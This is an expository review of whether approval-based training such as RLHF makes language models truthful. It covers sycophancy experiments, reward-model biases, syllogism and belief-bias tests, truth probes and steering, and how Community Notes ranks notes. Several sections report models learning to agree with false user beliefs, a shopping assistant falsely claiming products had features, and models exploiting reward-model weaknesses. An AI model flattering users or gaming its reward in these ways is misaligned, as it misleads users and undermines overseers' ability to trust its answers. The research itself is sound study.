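Suppose a driver wrongly believes that a cracked bridge is safe, and the original model agrees with him 20 per cent of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Tuning raises the rate of agreement to about 40 per cent with β at 1, and to about 65 per cent with β at 2. If correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 8 per cent with β at 1. If the original model never agrees with him, the rate stays at zero, because tuning multiplies the original probability, which is zero. Tuning also has little effect where the original model almost always answers the same way.

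To see how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken opinion to each. They generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, but reduced it and improved truthfulness on the others. Over the whole set of questions, a model fully tuned with RLHF was still more sycophantic than before tuning.

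The strength of people's preferences matters as well as their direction, so approval can favour truth if the best true answers are good enough. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are unconvincing and lose to an agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so clear that it wins 99 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins about 54 per cent of all comparisons. However, the Bradley–Terry model turns lopsided results into large differences in score, so the clear correction lifts the average score of the corrections slightly above that of the agreeing answers. Mild tuning would then reduce sycophancy, even though the judges preferred the agreeing answer in most comparisons.

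Mrinank Sharma and others found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Judges may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as on Chatbot Arena, because that person is especially likely to hold the belief in question. This matters for chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings, as GPT-4o did before OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update.

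### Length, confidence and faulty models of approval

Length and confidence can also win approval, as agreement does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers win more than their share of comparisons in preference data, and that RLHF greatly magnifies a slight tilt towards length. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that an assertive tone skews people's estimates of how many factual errors an answer contains. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related fault in reward models, which prefer assertive language whether or not the confidence reflects correctness.

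Some of these faults come from the reward model rather than the judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature of style, and the models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. A reward model like that is a poor model of approval, and a chatbot tuned against it may get worse for reasons unrelated to what people like. Wen and colleagues' experiments are less open to this objection, because new human judges saw the tuned models' answers and did approve of them more.

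Removing one bias can also make others worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers stop a reward model from favouring length, tuning puts more pressure on other features that raise the score, most likely agreement and confidence. It also cites a case where two length corrections made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer. Extra length can be useful detail as well as padding, so a reward model that ignores length altogether loses evidence about quality.

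*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a more precise repair. The researchers tested reward models on grade-school mathematics solutions of varying wordiness and found that wordiness could outweigh correctness in the scores. They then suppressed the part of the models' internal activity associated with length, which removed this bias without lowering baseline accuracy. But they could tell the repair had worked only because they knew which solutions were correct.

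Shapira and colleagues' proposed remedy for sycophancy also depends on someone knowing which beliefs are false. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and prove that the right penalty prevents tuning from increasing sycophancy while changing the tuned model as little as possible. In the driver's case, where every agreeing answer scores one point more, the penalty is one point. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

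### Giving the judge more to go on

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and improve the judge. *RLHS* did this in the simulated shop by letting the judge find out what happened after the purchase. The paper measures how well a customer did with a score called true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks what the customer asked for. If the product meets the requirement, true utility is the lowest price at which the customer could have met it, divided by the price paid.

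When the judge gave feedback at the end of the conversation, its satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In the second version, the researchers simulated the purchase and its result before asking for feedback. Satisfaction and true utility then rose together, and true utility ended above zero. When a customer asked for an 8K television and none was in stock, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the sets had that resolution, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

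Liang and colleagues had tuned the models only on shopping conversations, but the improvement carried over to other subjects. The hindsight version also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while the ordinary version did worse than the model they had started with. Both versions learned only from a judge's approval, but the hindsight judge knew which television the customer had received, so the assistant was less likely to win approval just by raising the customer's hopes.

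Collecting ratings in hindsight works well for purchases because the customer soon discovers a false claim. But a cracked bridge may carry lorries for years, and drivers who rated the assistant after a safe crossing would reward it for saying the bridge was sound. Hindsight helps only to the extent that the outcome has revealed the truth by the time the judge gives a rating.

Another option is to let judges look things up. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a tool that splits an answer into separate factual claims and checks each against a web search. They tested it on pairs of long factual answers, after introducing errors into one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63 per cent of the time without the tool and 81 per cent with it. But with a more detailed prompt, which had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored 78 per cent without the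 tool and 80 per cent with it. Human judges called nearly a fifth of the pairs ties and chose the right answer in about 77 per cent of the rest.

On mathematics and code, tools that ran programs helped in many but not all cases. Findeis and colleagues did not train a model on the improved verdicts, so whether a model that learns from the judge would also improve is untested. Developers have begun to give judges tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human judges who could use search engines and other AI models, under strict guidelines, while labelling preferences.

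The results of training also depend on what developers ask the judges to reward. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models stories in which, for example, someone asks an expert about a cake that the expert thinks deserves one star out of five. They used the models' choice of replies to estimate how much weight each model gave to informing the baker and to being kind. They trained two base models on two sets of feedback. Feedback designed to reward truthfulness, honesty and following instructions led to more weight on informing than Anthropic's human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness did. However, the choice of base model seemed to matter more than either the feedback or the training method, and a model that gives frank opinions may still get facts wrong.

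OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. People's approval can evidently discourage some popular errors. But InstructGPT also learned from demonstrations that people wrote, so its gain over GPT-3 may not come entirely from their ratings.

### Rewarding the right answer

With a correctness reward, a program replaces the judge. The model writes several solutions to the same question, the program checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more probable. A confident tone doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. Suppose two out of eight solutions are right and each right one gets 1 point. The average reward is 0.25, so the right solutions score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. One common method rescales these differences and adjusts the model in proportion to them.

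DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with this kind of reward and an equally weighted reward for formatting its answers correctly, using no approval data. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

A reward for correctness is only as reliable as the check behind it. A program that passes the two simplest tests may still be wrong, as Wen and colleagues' judges found. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a reward from a test or a proof checker favours wrong answers, the check was badly specified and can be corrected, whereas a reward learned from people's preferences may favour wrong answers because it accurately reflects what those people prefer.

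No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a summary leaves out what matters, so developers combine automatic checks with rewards based on human preferences. According to DeepSeek's published account, R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first learned from checked problems. A later stage mixed checks for mathematics, programming and logic with reward models for general requests. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The companies behind the leading closed models publish less about their mixtures, so outsiders can't say exactly how much each kind of reward contributes.

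A current model's skill at proving theorems or repairing programs may come from training on checked answers, from its training text, or from both, so its success doesn't show that approval could have taught it mathematics. Approval is more likely to have shaped its manner with users and its willingness to tell them they are wrong.

### Facts the models already had

None of these experiments tests a pure approval model. The shop assistant had the list of features, the reading model had the passage, and all the models had their training text. So the experiments test whether approval makes a model report facts that are available to it, not whether it could discover them from approval.

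On the question these experiments do test, the results depend on what the judge can find out before rating. An assistant trained on ratings from a customer who judged only the conversation said "yes" almost regardless of the facts. The assistant was more truthful when the customer saw the purchase before rating. A pure approval model would face the same incentives and have no other evidence to correct it.

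To test a system that models only approval, a researcher would have to start with an untrained network and train it only on sentences and their ratings. The sentences could describe a simulated town in an invented language, so that the researcher knew which bridges were sound and could control how often the judges inspected them. One copy of the network would learn from the judges' ratings and another from whether each sentence was true. The researcher would then measure how much the first copy's outputs changed when a girder cracked.

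## Tests for logical reasoning and for internal representations of truth

A system can give correct answers because it reasons well or because it repeats whatever sounds right. To tell these apart, researchers give language models arguments in which logic and plausibility conflict. They also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to see whether it represents a sentence as true or false regardless of what it outputs.

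### Belief bias

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two arguments as examples:

1. All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
2. All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid, because if both premises were true, whales would have to walk. Its conclusion is false only because not all mammals walk. The second is invalid even though all three of its sentences are true, because the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

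People often reject arguments like the first and accept arguments like the second. Irving and colleagues worried that this belief bias would affect the judges of debates. In everyday arguments, good logic and believable conclusions usually go together, so a system that approved of every argument with a believable conclusion would look fairly logical, but it would be wrong about both of these arguments.

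Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 arguments of this kind from sets of related words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". They asked ten models whether each argument was valid. These are the percentages that one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, got right when it answered at once and when it first wrote out its reasoning:

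| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, immediate answer | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid, immediate answer | 67.5 | 98.0 |
| Valid, after reasoning | 98.7 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, after reasoning | 86.6 | 100.0 |

When the model answered immediately, an implausible conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39 points, and a plausible one lowered its accuracy on invalid arguments by 31. The two gaps averaged about 35 points, but only about 10 when the model reasoned first. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to produce long reasoning, the average fell from 21 points to about 1.

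Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower when logic and believability conflicted than when they agreed. Twelve models did worse when the two conflicted, by as much as 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

Belief bias probably does not explain the largest of these gaps. The researchers counted conclusions made of invented words, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions were believable. On this test, a model that always answered "invalid" would get about 78 per cent right where logic and believability agreed and 26 per cent where they conflicted, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16 per cent of the valid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing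 plausible with implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, so a model that always gave the same answer would show no bias. The result for the best models in Poddar and colleagues' test still holds, because a model that is nearly always right cannot have a large bias of any kind.

Strong models now seldom get simple syllogisms wrong, though a weaker model that answers without reasoning still may.

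### Bias before and after approval training

An approval model trained on people with belief bias should acquire their bias. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in models that are now old. They compared a model's accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with its accuracy on similar arguments about invented things. The score is the difference, so 0.2 means the model was 20 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed.

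| Model | Training after the first stage | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | none | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | instruction tuning | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | none | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Most of the bias in the DaVinci models appeared with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests with suitable responses. The version with RLHF had only slightly more bias, and even that small increase may have another cause, because OpenAI has not published exactly how its models differ. Flan-T5 also became strongly biased after tuning on a collection of language tasks, without RLHF. The original models were less biased but not necessarily more logical. Among the DaVinci models, accuracy rose along with bias, and a model that is mostly guessing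 shows little bias because it does equally badly on questions about real things, such as whales, and invented ones, such as zimons.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), suggests that the bias starts even earlier, in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the instruction data that developers had used for the other, and then measured 32 biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data.

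After its original tuning, OLMo's belief-bias scores in this study were −0.32 on valid arguments and 0.53 on invalid ones. It wrongly rejected valid arguments with believable conclusions, and correctly rejected invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, more often than it did with arguments about invented things. These scores need careful interpretation, because a model that had simply become more likely to answer "invalid" when it recognised the words would get the same ones.

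Bertolazzi and colleagues guess that pretraining has this effect because most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument for something absurd. If they are right, belief bias can arise without any training on human approval.

Models that ranked higher with human voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also did better on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms. This doesn't mean that learning to please people improved their logic, because a generally stronger model would both please people more and reason better.

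### Consistency across related questions

Another test compares a model's answers to questions that are logically connected. To do this with degrees of confidence, a researcher needs a way to measure how strongly a model accepts a sentence. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing. Then

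credence in p = P(agreeing) / (P(agreeing) + P(disagreeing))

Suppose a model asked whether the bridge is safe gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.2 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.2 to evasions. Its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it is coherent, its other credences have to fit this one:

- Its credence that the bridge is *not* safe should be 0.25.
- Its credence that this bridge and the next one are both safe should be no higher than 0.75.
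- Its credence that both are safe should equal 0.75 multiplied by its credence that the next one is safe if this one is.

A model that agrees with whatever it is asked fails the first check, because it says "yes" to both "Is the bridge safe?" and "Is the bridge not safe?" The check won't catch a system trained on people who all rely on the builder's brochure, because their answers are consistent even if the brochure is wrong. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the measure covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

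In 2024, Daniel Paleka and others applied consistency checks to language models that forecast events. In their example, a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, so a gambler could bet against it for a guaranteed profit. Forecasters with more consistent predictions also tended to be more accurate. In the same year, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 language models on inferences involving "if" and "might". All made some basic mistakes, though fewer when they reasoned step by step.

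In a simpler check, Poddar and colleagues rewrote each of 40 arguments in three ways that do not affect its logic: with invented words, with its premises swapped, and with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 52 per cent. Consistency alone can mislead here too, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 75 per cent largely because it kept answering "invalid".

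### How a truth probe works

Approval training might teach a model to hide what it represents as true, and then tests of its answers would miss it. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to tell, from a model's activations alone, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built theirs in a fairly standard way:

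1. Collect true and false sentences that are otherwise alike, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia".
2. Run each sentence through the language model and record the activations at its last word or punctuation mark. A model processes text in a series of layers, and in the main model here, Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Subtract the average list from each one. Call the result h.
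4. Find a list of 4,096 weights, w, that makes the formula below give high values for true sentences and low values for false ones.
5. Test the probe on sentences that it was not trained on, preferably about other subjects.

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The formula has the same form as the one that turns reward scores into preferences. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Training these weights does not change the language model.

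The last step matters most. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 sentences about cities. A probe with that many weights could fit almost any labels for those sentences, even random ones. Success on new sentences about cities shows that the probe did more than fit arbitrary labels, but it may still have learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences about cities.

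### A consistency condition that too many features meet

Supervised probes need labels, and where people are mistaken the labels will be wrong. In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed finding truth without any. They turned each question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and looked for a direction on which the two answers get opposite values. If x is one answer and "not x" the other, the probe should satisfy

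p(x) + p(not x) = 1

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" trained probes on models' internal activations to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. A probe could meet this condition by giving 0.5 to everything, so the training also rewarded confidence. On average, the probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers, which raised hopes of finding out what a model represents as true even where people cannot check.

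Truth satisfies the condition, but so does every other feature that exactly one of the two answers has. Falsehood is the simplest example, because if p(x) and p(not x) add up to 1, so do 1 − p(x) and 1 − p(not x). Agreement with the brochure also works, with p(x) equal to 1 if the brochure agrees with x and 0 if it agrees with "not x". In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and others proved the general point that, however questions are sorted into two groups, giving "yes" a 1 in the first group and a 0 in the second, and giving "no" the opposite value, produces a perfect score.

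They also showed that this happens in practice. They added statements to film reviews saying what a character called Alice thought of them, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The problem is serious for an approval model because, if judges approve of exactly one of "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe", their approval meets the condition just as truth does, whichever one they approve of.

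In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to training probes on sentences labelled true or false. Probes trained on one subject also worked on others, and altering a model's activations along the direction the probes found made it treat false statements as true or true ones as false. Much of the research since then has tested how far these results hold.

### How far truth probes generalise

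Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe separates true sentences from false ones depends on the layer. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" sorted new sentences of that kind almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got sentences containing "not" almost exactly backwards, giving "The city of Paris is not in France" a higher score than "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers it got both kinds right.

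A probe that had picked up on whether a city and a country go together would make this mistake, because "Paris" and "France" go together with or without a "not" between them. This is the kind of association that worried Demski, and the early layers seem to contain little more. The middle layers contain something that takes "not" into account. The probe also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and".

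This result did not carry over to counting. Each probe's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe gives 0. On sentences saying how many of five listed cities were in a given country, a probe trained on such sentences scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57. Probes also did badly on sums with two or three operations.

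A model can't represent the truth of a sum it hasn't computed, however, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the same questions correctly. Some of these failures may therefore have occurred because the model was unable to answer the question, rather than because the probe was weak. The score of 0.82 at least partly rules this out for the five-city lists, because it shows that information about the right answer could be read from the model.

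Wording also affects the result. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and trained new probes, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. *Testing the Limits* used models with two to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Poulis and colleagues contrast their results with *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), in which probes carried over well to simple logical variations on a sentence but less well to broad quiz questions.

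### Probes where truth and expectation part

Almost everybody accepts the facts in these tests. To find out what a probe follows when someone would prefer a falsehood, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked models science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and gave an answer. If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they counted this as a sycophantic lie.

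They had also trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting the sycophantic lies, little better than guessing.

Some of these answers may not have been lies, so the results don't establish that truth probes fail exactly where the approved answer differs from the true one. A model that reads that a mathematician believes the answer is A has some reason to believe it too. If the model has changed its estimate, a good probe of what it represents as true should score the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues' labels depend on whether the model changed its answer, so they don't distinguish flattery from deference.

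In a second test, the researchers asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then gave it true and false statements to make. The user expects falsehoods in this setting, so the researchers labelled the *true* statements as lies. A probe would get nearly all of these labels wrong if it tracked only truth, and nearly all of them right if it tracked only what the user expects. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth did neither. A probe trained on this second test scored only 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it often got them backwards. A probe's output can evidently depend on both truth and expectation, and a training set in which the two always agree cannot reveal this.

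When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it worked on all of them. They take this to show that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. But a probe with thousands of weights could instead be combining several separate cues, such as one for facts and another for flattery. They also say that a probe may pick up a mixture of directions.

### Changing the activations

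A probe may detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering, and see whether its answer changes.

Bertolazzi and colleagues steered models with a validity direction and a truth direction. They computed the validity direction by taking a model's average activations when it was about to call an argument valid and subtracting the average when it was about to call one invalid. They computed the truth direction the same way, from judgments that single statements were true or false. In late layers, steering with the validity direction could reverse almost all of the model's validity judgments, and the same held for truth. More surprisingly, the truth direction often reversed validity judgments, and vice versa.

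The two directions were also alike, with a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.64, on a scale where directions that coincide score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. Higher similarity went with more belief bias across models and prompts. The researchers then added a direction that separated the task of judging arguments from the task of judging statements. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from about 35 points to 7 and slightly raised accuracy.

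This helps explain belief bias, but it is weaker evidence that models use a representation of truth. The researchers took their directions from the moment just before the model gave its verdict, and they sorted the examples by that verdict, not by the correct answer. Such a direction could represent only that the model is about to accept what it has read. To rule out something common to every choice between two labels, they compared the direction for validity with directions for harmlessness and for whether one term is broader than another, and found little similarity. But "true" and "valid" both express acceptance, and neither comparison involved acceptance.

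Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made a model more confident in correct answers, whereas steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore hardly rely on the general direction, even though that direction best fits the description of a representation of truth.

### What approval training changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after the training that makes them into assistants. In one experiment they gave a model a false sentence, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one point with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If the swap changed the model's verdict from false to true, that point mattered to its knowledge of the fact. The maps of these points in Llama-3.1-8B before and after this training correlated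 at 0.98 or higher on every set of sentences.

The truth direction was also very similar in both versions, and steering the assistant with the original model's direction worked. The direction for refusing harmful requests, which assistants learn mainly in later training, had changed much more. The comparison shows that later training, which included training on approval, left the direction for simple facts largely in place, but it doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

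Ying and colleagues found that later training made more difference. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the original version of Llama-3.3-70B's family, before that training, and 0.62 in the assistant. The two findings are compatible, because Du and colleagues studied plain statements about cities and numbers, while Ying and colleagues studied answers given to a user with an opinion. Tuning could leave a model's representation of facts intact but change how its answers relate to that representation. The shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* seems to have changed in this way too.

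These studies examined models that answer questions, not reward models. Whether a reward model represents truth separately from appeal is more relevant to the question about approval, but the evidence on that is only indirect. *One Bias After Another* reported that suppressing the activity associated with length left a reward model's accuracy intact, so length and correctness were at least partly separable in that model. To test whether truth and appeal are separable, a researcher could run a reward model on all four combinations of true or false and appealing or unappealing claims, train a probe on three of them and try it on the fourth. If the probe worked, it might be detecting something the model learned before it saw any ratings, because developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on a great deal of text. The researcher should therefore first try the same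 probe on the model as it was before the ratings.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that a representation has to meet, at least to some degree, before it counts as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy.* On subjects the model has good information about, the representation should mostly be right.
- *Coherence.* It should respect logic, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
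- *Uniformity.* The model should represent truth in the same way whatever the sentence is about.
- *Use.* The representation should affect what the model does.

No single condition is enough to show that a model represents truth internally. The method of Burns and others relied mainly on coherence, and it could pick up the opinion of Alice, a character mentioned in the prompt, instead of the truth. An accurate probe may read information that the model does not use.

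The directions that Poulis and colleagues found are accurate for simple facts but much less accurate for longer sums. They are incoherent in the early layers but follow the rules for "not" and "and" in the middle layers. Uniformity holds across Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth but weakens when the prompt changes or a user has an opinion. The evidence that models use these directions is the most mixed, because the directions that steer output best are either specific to one subject or close to the final verdict. On balance, middle-sized language models probably have something like beliefs about plain facts, but the evidence that a single representation of truth governs everything they output is much weaker.

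A representation of approval could meet all four criteria just as well. Suppose a direction in a model's activations tracks whether most people would accept a sentence. It will be accurate wherever most people are right, and coherent wherever their opinions are. It could easily be uniform, because people accept and reject sentences about every subject. A model trained to produce approved answers will also use it. Nearly everyone who has heard of Paris agrees that it is in France, so sentences about cities can't distinguish this direction from one that tracks truth.

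The most informative test statements are popular errors and unpopular truths, because truth and majority opinion differ on them. If a probe trained on statements about cities marks a common misconception as false, it is detecting something other than what most people accept. It could still be detecting what experts would accept, since a model trained on encyclopedias could represent that too.

### From readable truth to truth conditions

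A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the model's activations carry information about which sentences are true. This doesn't establish that the model has internal states with truth conditions, because carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire without representing it.

Steering experiments can also show that the model uses this information. On the teleosemantic account, a state has a truth condition only if it has also acquired the function of carrying the information, which no probe can establish because it depends on how training shaped the state. On a conceptual-role theory, the state's content depends on its connections to other states, so tests of negation and conjunction are direct evidence of that content. Under either theory, a researcher cannot infer a truth condition from a high probe score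 alone.

The truth direction was already present in Du and colleagues' original models, before any training on human ratings. Pretraining encourages such a representation because representing which statements are true helps a model predict the next word. Much of what people write is true, and someone who writes that Paris is in France will go on to write other things consistent with it. Approval training may then strengthen the representation, weaken its connection to the model's answers, or leave it unchanged.

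Finding a direction in a chatbot that separates true sentences from false ones is hardly any evidence that ratings could have produced it. A researcher might well find such a direction in a network trained only on ratings, since judges approve of many sentences because they are true. To learn whether the direction tracked truth or only the judges' approval, she would have to test it on sentences the judges got wrong.

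## Deployed systems that rank by approval

An experimenter can train two copies of a model and change only the reward, which nobody can do with a public website. But a website has many real judges, and people who learn what wins approval and change what they write to win it. Approval decides which fact-checking notes the public sees on X and which chatbots rank highest on the best-known leaderboards. In April 2025 it also helped shape a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

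### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers on X write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if it scores well enough. The main scoring formula uses only a table of who rated which note and how. It doesn't use the text of the note or the post, or any label for whether the note is correct. This makes it the closest system here to a pure approval model, although the raters can read the notes and follow their links.

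Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, give the formula. It predicts the rating that a rater u will give a note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u), the rater term, is how lenient this rater is.
- i(n), the note term, is how much people like this note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.
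- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm looks for the single scale that best explains which raters like the same notes, without being given the viewpoints in advance. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) interprets the product as ideological alignment, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides of the scale "camps".

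The algorithm chooses the terms that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large terms. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can. In the original version, a note appeared under the post if its note term was at least 0.40.

Suppose someone posts that the old bridge is safe, and someone else writes a note in reply claiming that the council is hiding cracks to save money. Ninety critics of the council rate this note helpful, and ten supporters rate it unhelpful. Another note links to an inspection report on a cracked girder, and fifty raters from each camp rate it helpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.5 and every rater term be 0, with critics at +1 and supporters at −1 on the viewpoint scale.

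For the note about the council, a viewpoint factor of 0.5 and a note term of 0 would predict every rating correctly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the critics and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the supporters. With the penalties included, the best fit is a viewpoint factor of about 0.47 and a note term of about 0.02. The note does not appear, even though 90 per cent of its raters liked it. It would have appeared under an earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful".

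A viewpoint factor would not improve the fit for the note about the inspection, because it would raise the prediction for one camp and lower it for the other. Only the note term can raise both. The best fit is a note term of about 0.43 and a viewpoint factor of 0, so this note appears. If 50 critics had liked it and no supporters had rated it, the ratings would not show whether the critics liked its content or the side it took. Because the note term is penalized more heavily, most of their approval would go to the viewpoint factor, and the note term would be only about 0.08.

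Twitter explained the design in 2022 as a counterweight to ranking by engagement, which tends to spread divisive material.

### How accurate the notes are, and how rare

For a study in *JAMA*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 Community Notes on X about COVID-19 vaccines (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). They found 97 per cent entirely accurate, 2 per cent partly accurate and 0.5 per cent inaccurate (ASCP, *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds*, 2024). That is impressive for a subject that attracts many falsehoods, but the figures don't show how much the ranking contributed, because the people who write notes about vaccines may have written accurate ones anyway.

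Wojcik and colleagues tested the ranking in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by an algorithm like theirs were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. Notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent. In a later survey, the new algorithm's notes reduced it by about 26 per cent. The researchers call such notes "objectively informative", but they measured whether a note changed people's minds. A persuasive false note about an accurate post would also have done well by that measure.

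Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 per cent carried a displayed note. A note appeared on 7.0 per cent of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6 per cent of those it judged true. Whether a post is true therefore makes some difference to whether a note appears, but most false posts carry no note.

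Grok judged about half of these posts true, so given the two rates, roughly one in five displayed notes was on a post that Grok considered accurate. Not all of those notes were mistakes, since more than a third only added context or corrected a detail. Grok is also a rough measure of truth. Thomas Renault and others found that an earlier version agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 per cent of the time.

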